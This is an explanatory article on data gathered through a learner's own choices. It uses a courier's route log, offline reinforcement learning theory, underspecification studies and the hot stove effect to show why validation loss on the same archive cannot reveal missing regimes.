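# Data gathered by the learner's own choices, and the gaps that validation loss cannot show

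## How a policy's choices decide what its data contain

In endogenous data collection, the choices of a learner or decision maker determine what can be observed. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. A robot's camera films only the rooms the robot enters. The resulting data reflect both the world and the choices of whoever collected them, and anyone who trains a model on the data inherits the gaps those choices left.

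Several fields ran into the problem separately and gave it different names. Epidemiologists discuss it under "positivity", medical statisticians under "verification bias", and machine learning researchers under "selective labels" or "coverage". Much of the mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs to choose actions by the rewards those actions bring. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline form as learning from a fixed store of past experience, with no chance to try anything new. Researchers use it when trial and error would be too expensive or dangerous, as in treating patients.

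### A courier's log

Suppose a courier carries a parcel across town once a day by one of two roads. She takes road A unless it is closed, and then she takes road B. After each trip she writes down whether A was open, which road she took and how long the trip lasted. After 1,000 trips, her log has 990 on road A and 10 on road B, all on days when A was closed.

| | Trips on road A | Trips on road B |
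|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day (A open) | 990 | 0 |
| A closed | 0 | 10 |

A *state* is the situation in which someone acts, which in this table is either "ordinary day" or "A closed". A *policy* is the rule by which a person, institution or program chooses its next action from what it has observed. The rule need not be explicit. Because it may involve chance, it is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. For the courier, $\pi(\text{A} \mid \text{ordinary day}) = 1$. The log is her *archive*, the stored records from which someone might later train a model.

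A *regime* is a group of situations that obey the same relations, such as normal traffic. One ordinary Tuesday on road A is a fair guide to the next, because the same things slow the courier down on both. That kind of inference gets much shakier from one regime to another. When road A closes, its traffic has to go somewhere, and a good part of it probably ends up on B, so the ten recorded trips on B may have been a lot slower than a trip there on an ordinary day. (Or they may not. Nothing in the log settles it.)

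The two zeros in the table have different causes. Nobody can drive down a closed road. On an ordinary day, road B is open and the courier knows the way, but she has never taken it. Road B on an ordinary day is a *missing regime*, one that can occur in use but is absent, or almost absent, from the data.

Now suppose a delivery firm acquires the log and wants to route its own vans using a model that predicts travel times. The firm would normally split the trips at random, fit the model to one part, the *training set*, and test it on the rest, the *held-out set*. The model's average error on the held-out trips is its *validation loss*. A low validation loss is good evidence that the model predicts well for trips like those in the log. But the held-out trips come from the same log, so they don't include any ordinary-day trips on road B either.

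### The visitation distribution

The courier makes one choice per trip. Most learners make many in a row, and an early choice affects which states come up later. A driver who turns left at the first junction never has to decide anything at the junctions on the right-hand side of town. To describe what a policy puts into its data, one therefore needs a quantity that covers whole sequences of choices. The standard one is the discounted visitation distribution, which Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call the discounted state-action occupancy:

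$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}[s_t = s,\; a_t = a]$$

The innermost term, $\Pr_{\pi}[s_t = s, a_t = a]$, is the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. This probability depends on where the agent starts, how the world responds to each action, and the policy. The agent controls only the policy, but changing it changes the probabilities, and therefore the data, even if the world stays the same.

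The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives step $t$ a weight of $\gamma^t$, so later steps count less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, step 0 has weight 1, step 1 has weight 0.9, and step 10 has weight of about 0.35. The sum includes every step, so a visit counts whenever it happens. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$, so multiplying by $(1-\gamma)$ makes $d^{\pi}$ a probability distribution. Equivalently, if the learner stopped for good with probability $1-\gamma$ after every action, $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ would be the probability that the last action was $a$, taken in state $s$.

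Real logs weight every step equally instead of discounting later ones, but this hardly affects which state-action pairs are missing. As long as $\gamma$ is above zero, every step has positive weight in $d^{\pi}$, so $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is zero exactly when the policy never produces that pair.

The courier's trips have only a step 0, so with $\gamma = 0$ and $0^0$ counted as 1, the formula reduces to its step-0 term. If the shares in her log are the true probabilities, her policy gives probability 0.99 to "ordinary day, road A", 0.01 to "A closed, road B", and 0 to the other two combinations.

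The distribution also splits into two factors, which *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a \mid s),$$

how often the learner is in the state, times how often she takes the action once there. A product is zero when either factor is zero. So a combination can be absent because the learner never gets to the state, or because she gets there and never does that particular thing.

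### An archive as a mixture of past policies

Few archives come from a single policy. Couriers retire, hospitals revise their guidelines, and a program in training changes its own behaviour as it goes. *A Behavior Regularized Implicit Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats such an archive as a union of parts, one for each policy that gathered data, and weights each part by that policy's share of the total running time. Applied to state-action pairs, with $K$ past policies and weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, this gives

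$$d^{D}(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, d^{\pi_k}(s,a).$$

The left-hand side is the *collection distribution*, which describes how often situations and actions appear in the archive. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same expression but attaches a weight to each recorded run. The weights are then adjusted so that a few good runs count for more in training than the many mediocre ones.

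Adjusting the weights cannot make the sum positive where every past policy has a zero, because every term there is zero. Suppose the courier retires and her successor logs another 1,000 trips by the same rule. The archive doubles, but the cell for road B on an ordinary day is still empty. If the successor instead takes road B on one ordinary day in a hundred, that combination gets a probability of $0.5 \times 0.99 \times 0.01$, or about 0.005, which is about ten trips in the joint archive of 2,000.

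Even many policies together may not have tried everything, because past policies are rarely independent of one another. In the usual training loop, as Levine and colleagues describe it, each new policy adds its experience to a common store, and the next policy learns from that store. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) also allows for archives in which later policies adapted to earlier results. A new courier who learned the route from the old one will probably ignore road B too.

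Whether a gap matters depends on how the model will be used. The *target distribution* gives the frequency with which each combination of situation and action will appear in that use. The *support* of a distribution is everything it gives a probability above zero, and *data coverage* is how adequately the collection distribution weights everything in the target distribution's support. Jiang and Xie measure coverage by dividing each combination's target probability by its collection probability and taking the largest ratio, where any positive number divided by zero counts as infinite.

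Suppose the firm plans to send its vans down road B on every ordinary day, so the target probability of that combination is 0.99. Against the first courier's log alone, the ratio is infinite. Against the joint archive, which adds the more adventurous successor's trips, it is about 200. That is finite but still large, since ten trips would have to represent nearly all of the firm's driving. The definition of a missing regime therefore includes "almost absent" to cover cases like this.

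Prediction is sometimes possible even when the ratio is infinite. Jiang and Xie also describe weaker requirements, under which the data need only cover the features that the model uses. If travel time depended only on distance, the 990 trips on road A would be enough to predict times on road B. But the firm would have to know beforehand that only distance matters. Even the milder assumption that the road and the closure each add a fixed number of minutes is not enough. Every trip on B took place during a closure, so the firm cannot separate the two effects using the log.

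### Three ways for a regime to go missing

Sometimes a state is missing from the data because the policy never leads to it. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained three agents in the same simulated maze, where a small ball has to travel from the top left to a goal at the bottom right, and mapped the places in each agent's stored experience after a million steps. The first agent earned reward only for the task, and its stored experience covered certain routes to the goal but left out much of the maze. The second also earned a bonus for visiting places where several learned models disagreed in their predictions, and the third earned only that bonus. The second and third agents spread their visits much more evenly. Since the maze was the same, the difference came from what each agent was rewarded for.

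In other cases the learner reaches the state but never tries the action, as with the courier. She has been at the fork on 990 ordinary mornings, so a count of those days would suggest excellent coverage and make the gap easy to overlook. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) gives an example from medicine in which the gap is deliberate. Doctors do not give penicillin to patients with a known penicillin allergy, except by occasional mistake, so hospital records include plenty of allergic patients but almost none who were given penicillin. Hardly anyone would want to fill this gap, because withholding the drug is sensible.

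Finally, someone may act without recording the outcome. Suppose the courier does try road B on ordinary days, but her phone loses its signal there and doesn't record the travel time. Machine learning researchers speak of *selective labels* when an earlier decision determines which outcomes are available. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a decision maker sees an applicant's details, computes a score, accepts the applicant if the score reaches a threshold, and learns the outcome only after acceptance. The data then include the details of all rejected applicants, but not what they would have done if accepted.

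An untried action and an unrecorded outcome can be hard to distinguish. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses defendants whom a judge detains before trial, which leaves no record of the outcome that a risk tool is supposed to predict. That outcome can be described as missing, or release can be described as an action that nobody tried with those defendants. An untested patient is a clearer case of an unrecorded outcome, because the patient either has the disease or does not, and only the test result is missing. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) treats the two problems as closely related and notes that medical statisticians had described the one involving untested patients, as verification bias, by 1983.

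### Noise, overfitting, bad luck and change

A model can also fail for other reasons, which have different remedies. One is measurement noise, the scatter in outcomes when the situation stays the same. For example, two trips on road A on similar mornings might take 21 and 24 minutes. Jiang and Xie give the standard decomposition, in which a model's average squared error is the distance between its predictions and the true averages, plus the scatter of individual outcomes around those averages. No model can remove the scatter, but with enough trips we can estimate the average as closely as we like. However, more trips by the courier's rule don't improve the estimate for road B on an ordinary day.

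A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training set, such as the courier being slow on three Thursdays in March. Held-out data are good at exposing this fault because a separate sample of trips does not repeat the same accidents.

A gap caused by bad luck in sampling looks much more like a missing regime. Zivich and colleagues construct a small data set in which all 15 members of one subgroup took the action under study, leaving no members who did not. The data fit two different populations. In one, members of the subgroup cannot go without the action. In the other, 1% of them go without it, but the sample happened to include none of those members, which would occur about 86% of the time ($0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$). Only outside knowledge can decide between the two. The courier's gap fits neither case exactly. She could take road B on an ordinary day, but her rule never sends her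 there, so more data would not fill the gap. Another 10,000 trips by the same rule would add about 100 trips on road B during closures and none on an ordinary day.

The world can also change after collection ends. If the city narrows road A next year, the 990 trips will describe the old road, however thorough the log was. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* separately measures the difference between the old and new environments and the coverage that past policies left behind. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, also list omission and drift as distinct failures in the data behind a predictive model. The courier's gap already existed on the day she closed her log, before any road had changed. The two problems can also occur together. If the city opens a road C tomorrow, the world will have changed and the archive will have a new missing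 regime that the courier's choices did not cause.

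## Why held-out data from the same archive cannot expose a missing regime

The delivery firm cares about the *target risk*, the model's average loss over the trips its own vans will make. A *loss* is the penalty for one prediction, such as the number of minutes by which it misses, and a *risk* is an average loss over some distribution. The firm can use the courier's log to estimate only one part of the target risk. Holding out more trips from the log lets the firm estimate its validation loss as precisely as it likes, but doesn't help it estimate the rest of the target risk.

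### Splitting the target risk

Let $d^D(s,a)$ be the collection distribution, $d^T(s,a)$ the target distribution, and $L_f(s,a)$ the average loss of model $f$ when someone takes action $a$ in state $s$. The target risk is then

$$R_T(f) = \underbrace{\sum_{d^D(s,a)>0} d^D(s,a)\,\frac{d^T(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}\,L_f(s,a)}_{\text{inside the archive's support}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{d^D(s,a)=0} d^T(s,a)\,L_f(s,a)}_{\text{outside it}}$$

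Each sum adds up target probability times loss. Multiplying and dividing by $d^D$ in the first sum leaves its value unchanged, but turns it into an average over the archive, with each loss weighted by the ratio of target to collection probability. The firm can therefore estimate that sum from held-out trips.

Suppose the model's predictions are off by 2 minutes on average on road A and by 8 minutes on road B during closures. Over trips like the courier's, its risk is $0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 8 = 2.06$ minutes. If the firm expects closures to be ten times as common next year, it can estimate the model's risk without any new trips by giving the trips on B a weight of 10 and the trips on A a weight of $0.9/0.99$. The risk is then $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 8 = 2.6$ minutes.

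The reweighting requires two conditions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) states them for classifiers. Everything the model will encounter must lie inside the archive's support, and the outcomes in each recorded situation must follow the same distribution as before. Narrowing road A would break the second condition. A trip on road B on an ordinary day breaks the first, so it belongs to the other sum, where nobody has measured $L_f(s,a)$.

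### Two models that no held-out trip can separate

Suppose the trips on road A averaged 22 minutes and the ten trips on road B averaged 42. Two analysts at the firm each fit a model to the log. One predicts trip time from the road alone, and the other only from whether A is open that day.

| | Trips in the log | Road model | Day model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road A, ordinary day | 990 | 22 min | 22 min |
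| Road B, A closed | 10 | 42 min | 42 min |
| Road B, ordinary day | 0 | 42 min | 22 min |

Both are reasonable models. In the log, the courier takes road B exactly when A is closed, so the travel time can be predicted equally well from either fact. Every held-out trip belongs to one of the first two rows, where the two models make the same prediction and so the same error. Their validation losses are equal however the firm splits the log and whichever loss function it uses.

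Now the firm adopts a policy of making half its trips on road B and half on road A, all on ordinary days. The road model predicts an average of $0.5 \times 42 + 0.5 \times 22 = 32$ minutes, and the day model predicts 22. The models disagree by 20 minutes on half the trips, so their averages differ by 10 minutes, which could easily change how many vans the firm buys.

In general, let $f$ and $g$ be any two models that agree everywhere on the support of $d^D$. For a held-out sample of any size $m$ drawn from $d^D$,

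$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f(s_i,a_i),y_i\big) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(g(s_i,a_i),y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $y_i$ the recorded outcome. The two sides match term by term, so this is an exact equality and not a statement about averages in the long run. Meanwhile the target risks can differ by as much as the loss function allows, because $f$ and $g$ may do anything at all outside the support.

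We can also hold the model fixed and vary the world. Imagine two towns that differ only in how long road B takes on an ordinary day, 22 minutes in one and 42 in the other. The courier would write the same log in both, so no calculation on the log can reveal which town she lives in. Garg and colleagues prove a result of this kind. Even someone who knows the full source distribution (in effect, has infinitely many labelled records) and how often each input will occur in use can't work out an unrestricted model's accuracy in use unless their assumptions determine how outcomes depend on inputs there. No single method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of change, including Garg and colleagues' own, which uses the model's confidence scores. In their experiments, its estimates were two to four times closer to the true accuracy than those of earlier methods, but they say it must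 fail on some changes.

Random splitting can hide a gap even when the records are exhaustive. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) gives an example from two-digit addition. A baseline program reconstructs only local rules, each of which maps two digits and an incoming carry to a digit and an outgoing carry. When the researchers held out a random 20% of the sums, the other 80% still contained every local rule, and the baseline scored perfectly. It failed when they held out sums by structure, for instance by the pattern of carries, and the random test alone would not have revealed this failure.

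### Rare regimes and absent ones

The equality above holds only if the regime's collection probability is exactly zero, although with a small positive probability the result on a given day may look much the same.

Suppose a regime makes up 0.001 of the collection distribution, such as trips on evenings when crowds from a football final fill the town centre. The probability that a sample of 1,000 independent records contains none from this regime is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. For a held-out set of 200, it is about 0.82. Suppose also that the model's loss is 100 minutes higher in this regime than elsewhere, which would be disastrous for a courier. The regime adds only $0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$ minutes to the average loss. If losses on other trips have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the average over 1,000 held-out trips has a standard error of about 0.16 minutes, which is larger than the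 regime's contribution.

More data helps when a regime is rare. With 10,000 records, the probability of missing it falls to about 0.00005, and the firm can expect about ten examples. If it then reports the loss for those evenings separately instead of averaging it with the rest, the 100 minutes will stand out. A regime absent from the archive will be missed with probability 1, whether there are 1,000 records or ten million, and the firm can't report its loss separately because there are no examples to measure.

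A regime that is rare in the archive can also become common in use. If the firm wins a contract to serve the stadium and half its trips fall on such evenings, the same excess loss adds 50 minutes to the average instead of 0.1.

### Estimating the probability of what nobody has seen

The simplest way to estimate how common an unseen event could be is the *rule of three*. An event of probability $p$ fails to occur in $n$ independent draws with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to $-3$. So after $n$ independent draws without the event, we can say with 95% confidence that its frequency is below $3/n$.

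None of the 1,000 trips in the courier's log took road B on an ordinary day. By the rule of three, fewer than 0.3% of her trips are of that kind. This is correct (the true figure is zero), but it describes only her habits, and the firm intends to make half its trips on road B. The rule has the same limit when applied to errors. If a model never missed by more than half an hour on 1,000 held-out trips, such misses probably occur on fewer than 3 in 1,000 trips like hers.

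The *Good-Turing estimate* approximates the *missing mass*, the total probability of all the kinds of item that do not occur in a sample. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and notes a modern use in genetics, where researchers want to know how many more genomes they must sequence to find most of the variants. The estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes it. If we set aside one record at random, it is new to the remaining records exactly when it was the only one of its kind. The share of such records is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next record will be of a new kind. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017),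 the bias of this estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records in the sample.

The log contains two kinds of trip, one with 990 records and one with 10. Neither kind appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero. This is right for the courier, whose next trip will almost certainly be of a kind she has logged before. But the estimate is reliable only if the next record comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so it doesn't apply to a van with a new routing policy, even on the first morning.

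In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) build a measure of deployment risk on this idea. They add up the probability of all states that appear fewer than $\tau$ times in the data, and split a model's accuracy into a part from these states and a part from the rest. In a public sample of 275 hospital admissions, with the main diagnosis code as the state, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five records. They found a similar figure for movement data from wearable sensors.

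These numbers depend heavily on how finely one divides the states. In one of the wearable data sets, adding sensor tilt and movement intensity to the activity label raised the number of distinct states from 14 to 78. Pal and colleagues also use the observed frequencies as probabilities, which gives every unseen state a probability of zero, so their 95% consists of states that appear one to four times. More importantly, their definition assumes that the training sample consists of independent draws from the distribution the model will meet in use. That may be reasonable for a hospital that keeps admitting the same mix of patients. With endogenous collection, the measure is still useful for showing how thinly the archive covers its own distribution, but it gives no figure for road B.

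### When the archive reaches everything

Suppose now that the archive does contain some of everything the target requires, and that the ratio $d^T(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$ never exceeds some number $C$. The second sum in the decomposition vanishes. Every weight in the first is at most $C$, and losses are never negative, so

$$R_T(f) \le C \cdot R_D(f),$$

where $R_D(f)$ is the risk under the collection distribution, the quantity that validation loss estimates. In words, the target risk is at most $C$ times the validation risk. As with the reweighting, outcomes in each combination must stay as they were.

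This guarantee is useful when $C = 2$, because an average error of 3 minutes in validation means an average of at most 6 in use. For the joint archive of the courier and her successor, where $C$ was about 200, the limit is 600 minutes, which is too large to be useful. No proof can tighten it without further assumptions, because all the error might be in the ten trips on road B on ordinary days. If the firm instead reweights a held-out fifth of the archive, it will have about two of those trips, each counted 200 times. When the ratio is infinite, there is no bound.

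Reinforcement learning has a stricter version of this condition, called *concentrability*. A learner that will choose its policy after studying the archive doesn't yet know its target distribution. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require the bound for every distribution that any policy could produce at any step:

$$\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C \quad \text{for all } (s,a) \text{ and every reachable } \nu.$$

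Here $\mu$ is the collection distribution. They credit the original definition to Munos in 2003 (and spell it "concentratability"). For fitted Q-iteration, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of actions by repeated regression on a fixed archive, they show that it is enough to have

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}\right)$$

records to find a policy whose value falls short of the best by at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the maximum possible value, with probability at least $1-\delta$. $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate value functions and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The result also needs the candidates to include the true optimal value function and to stay within the same set after each regression step. The number of records grows in direct proportion to $C$, so an archive with ten times worse coverage needs ten times as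 many.

Chen and Jiang also prove that in some environments $C$ is large even if someone can choose the archive freely. They use a tree in which each step is a choice between branches and only the ends of the branches give a reward, one of them slightly more often than the others. With two choices per step and 20 steps, there are $2^{20}$ ends, a little over a million. Any archive must give at least one end a probability of less than one in a million, and some policy goes straight there, so $C$ is more than a million. In other environments $C$ can be small. If an agent receives endlessly varied camera images but there are only a few underlying positions, a mixture of several policies can keep $C$ no larger than the number of positions times the number of actions. Chen and Jiang mention data with zero probability on important states and actions in a footnote, as a counterexample too easy to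 be interesting. The courier's archive is an unintended example of such data.

Concentrability seems to be a stronger condition than necessary. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) considers a choice between two options, where the archive contains many records of the good one and hardly any of the bad one. Finding a good policy should be easy, but $C$ can become enormous because the condition also requires coverage of policies that choose the bad option. For the firm, the gap on road B does no harm to the travel-time predictions as long as the vans stick to the courier's rule, though this doesn't show that A is the better road. The infinite ratio matters when the firm wants a prediction for road B or lets a program choose routes by comparing predicted times.

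### Equal scores and different behaviour in trained models

The road model and the day model are invented examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested whether real training produces such pairs, using a range of systems. They call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. They usually trained the same model several times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the arbitrary starting values), and then tested all the copies under conditions that the training data did not represent.

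Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet photograph collection. On ordinary held-out photographs, their average score was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Scores on ordinary photographs did not predict which copies would do best on corrupted ones, since every confidence interval for the correlation with a corrupted-image score included zero.

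In a medical example, the researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The training images came from four types of camera. On images from a fifth type, the copies' scores varied more than on the standard test set. Two copies whose probability estimates were about equally reliable on the familiar cameras differed markedly in reliability on the new one. The fifth camera supplied only 287 images, but sampling error would not readily explain the extra variation ($p = 0.007$).

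The effect also occurs in linear models. The same researchers built 1,000 of them to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants are almost always inherited together, so the models could use different variants from each cluster and still do about equally well on British test data. A model's performance on that data was only weakly correlated with its performance on people outside the British group (the rank correlation was 0.135). As in the courier example, two features occur together in the archive, so validation loss hardly depends on which one the model uses, but elsewhere the two features do not reliably occur together.

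The courier's two models make the same prediction on every held-out trip, so no look at the held-out data could tell them apart. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies, however, disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary ImageNet test images, and this didn't show in the average score because their mistakes balanced out. So validation loss also misses some differences that a closer look at the held-out data would show.

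Later work has found the same pattern in newer systems. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) trained 50 candidates for each of several medical image tasks, and between 85% and 100% of them were statistically indistinguishable from the first one on the validation set. Choosing the best of the 50 narrowed the field, in one case to 16.3% of candidates, but never to a single model. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to the usual statistical comparison of two medical imaging methods, which raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one is better. In *Losing the name before the box* (2026), two versions of an object detector adapted to a narrow domain reached the same score within it, 18.16, yet covered 61.13 and 72.50 points of a held-out group. (The second version is a point on an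 interpolation curve, not a separate training run.)

As evidence on the other side, Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that performance on familiar and unfamiliar data is strongly correlated across a wide range of models and changes in the data. *Losing the name before the box* quotes this finding and treats the two results as compatible, because they hold different things fixed. Across architectures and training times, models that do much better on familiar data also tend to do better on unfamiliar data, but models with the same score on familiar data can still differ widely on unfamiliar data. Plotting such a correlation also requires labelled data from the unfamiliar side. Nobody has that data for a missing regime, so we can only guess whether the trend extends that far.

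Validation loss can mislead even when the archive contains what the task needs. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study language models that produce several answers and keep the best one, so a good answer only has to appear sometimes. In a graph reasoning task, the models' average fit to the data kept improving during training, while the probability they gave to some good answers could fall. Chen, Huang and colleagues use "coverage" for a property of the trained model, not the archive. They assume that the archive covers the task adequately, remarking that there is little hope otherwise.

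### What outside knowledge can add

People regularly make predictions beyond the archive, and often do it well. Engineers, for example, calculate the load at which a bridge will fail without having watched that bridge fail. The argument so far places no limits on $f$ and $g$ outside the support, but a sensible person would rule out most of the possibilities at once.

Suppose the firm learns from a map that road B is 30 kilometres long with a speed limit of 60 kilometres an hour. No lawful trip on it can take less than 30 minutes, so the firm can rule out the day model, which predicts 22 minutes. A thousand held-out trips could not separate the two models, but the firm can now do so without any ordinary-day trips on road B.

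Assuming that trip times change smoothly with rainfall can also help. If the log covers rainfall of up to 20 millimetres, and each further millimetre adds at most half a minute, then a trip in 25 millimetres of rain takes at most 2.5 minutes longer than one in 20. This bound loosens with distance from the data, so it is most useful just beyond the logged range. It fails if an underpass floods at 23 millimetres, because a single millimetre could then add much more than half a minute.

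A known equation can be extrapolated further, provided that the data determine its parameters. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with the standard epidemic model, in which $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person is infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 1.2$ with $D = 1$ both give growth of 0.2 a day, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first epidemic and about 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the same equations that had generated their data, so the form of the model was exactly right, yet their predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

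A measurement from another source allows an inference beyond the support of the case counts. If doctors establish from patients that $D$ is 10 days, $\beta$ has to be 0.3, and the model predicts the peak before anyone has seen it. Epidemiologists constrain real forecasts this way, using data on the course of infection and on how often people meet.

An *invariance*, a relation that stays the same from one setting to another, can have the same effect. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, observe that many models perform well on data quite unlike their training data, which the usual theory rarely predicts. They assume a kind of invariance between the source and the target, and work out when source data alone are enough for accurate classification, when unlabelled target examples are also needed, and when those examples must be labelled. *(Almost) Provable Error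 Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) instead considers only simple labelling rules that agree with the source data. It also states that bounding the error is impossible without some assumption.

So the reply succeeds when the assumption is true, but the archive can't confirm the assumption outside its own support. For any world in which the assumption holds everywhere, there is another in which outcomes differ only outside that support, so that the assumption fails there. Both worlds produce the same archive and the same validation loss. In their survey of predictive models, Wang and colleagues make the corresponding point that a good fit to past transitions gives no direct evidence about a changed regime.

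Validation can refute an assumption that already fails on the recorded trips. If the firm assumes that travel time depends only on distance, but two equally long stretches of road A take very different times, it should drop that assumption. Passing such a test is some reason to trust an assumption, but only to the extent that the missing regime works like the recorded ones, which is still in question.

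There is better reason to trust physical laws on road B, because the evidence for them comes from outside the delivery firm's trips. People have tested conservation of energy in thousands of other settings, and those tests justify using it on road B. A rule that a network has learned from the log hasn't been tested in this way, even if it is correct.

A researcher can learn a little more from the archive by removing a whole recorded regime from the training data and testing on it, as meteorologists have done with the strongest cyclones. This shows whether a model can extrapolate across that gap. Whether it can do the same for a regime with no records again depends on how similar the two gaps are. In the courier's town, it would be easier to send a van down road B on a few ordinary mornings and time it.

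## People who stop trying what once went badly

Sending a van down road B on a few ordinary mornings only helps if the firm keeps trying the road after a bad trip. Suppose the first van gets stuck behind a rubbish lorry for half an hour, and the firm goes back to road A for good. Its log now includes an accurate time for an ordinary-day trip on road B, but that trip is a poor guide to how long the road usually takes, and the firm will never record another.

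Learners tend to repeat what went well and avoid what went badly. If a first experience is misleadingly good, they come back and later experience corrects the impression, but if it is misleadingly bad, they stay away and nothing corrects it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, hot or cold. They use the effect to explain caution and resistance to change, which people usually attribute to character or culture.

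### An accurate record of a good option

Suppose a learner can choose, as often as she likes, between an option that yields +3 or −1 with equal chance and one that always yields 0. The first option averages +1, so it is better, but she doesn't know this. She tries it, keeps a running total, and switches to the second for good if the total ever falls below zero.

Let $r$ be the probability that her total ever drops one point below where it is now. With probability 1/2, this happens on the next try. Otherwise the total rises by 3 and then has to lose 4 points, one at a time. Each of those drops has the same probability $r$, because the payoffs don't depend on what came before. So

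$$r = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}r^4.$$

The equation has two solutions between 0 and 1, $r = 1$ and $r \approx 0.54$. The first cannot be right, because a total that grows by 1 per try on average has some chance of never falling below its starting point. So out of 100 such learners, about 54 abandon the better option, 50 of them after a single try.

Every record these learners hold is accurate. Learners who quit always do so with a total of exactly −1, so their average is −1 if they quit after one try and −0.2 if they quit after five. The averages of learners who never quit approach +1. Some of them start with a +3 and overestimate the option at first, but the error shrinks as they keep trying it. Much later, the whole group's estimates of what the option pays would average about −0.05.

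If the option instead pays exactly +1 every time, nobody abandons it. An observer who compared the two groups might conclude that people dislike risk, although the rule they follow includes nothing about risk.

The courier's log had no ordinary-day trips on road B because her rule never sent her there. Here the learner does try the option, but the number of records she collects depends on the early results. If she committed to ten tries before judging, her total would be negative only if she won two or fewer times, which has a probability of about 5%.

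The bias can appear even if the learner doesn't quit. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who only take fewer samples of what they think is worse. Suppose the learner tries the option once more after a first loss, but nine more times after a first win. Her expected final average is 0 after the loss and 1.2 after the win. The mean of the two is 0.6, below the true value of 1.

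### The BeanFest experiments

*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) studied the effect with a computer game called BeanFest. In the first experiment, 88 students had to survive on a planet where the only food was beans, which varied in shape and number of speckles. Each of 36 beans appeared three times. Eating a bean added or removed 10 units of energy, and every turn used up 1 unit whatever the player did. Players saw a bean's effect only if they ate it. The good and bad beans lay in scattered regions of the grid of shapes and speckles, so a simple rule such as "avoid speckled beans" would not work.

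Afterwards, the players sorted beans into good and bad without any feedback. They correctly sorted 77% of the bad beans they had encountered but only 61% of the good ones. Guessing would have given 50%.

The second experiment, with 208 students, tested whether players learned the bad beans better because bad outcomes make a stronger impression. One group saw what each bean would have done even when they refused it, and learned good and bad beans equally well. Players who saw only the effects of beans they accepted learned the bad beans much better than the good ones. If bad outcomes made a stronger impression, both groups should have shown this gap. It made no difference whether the instructions described the game as winning points or as avoiding losses.

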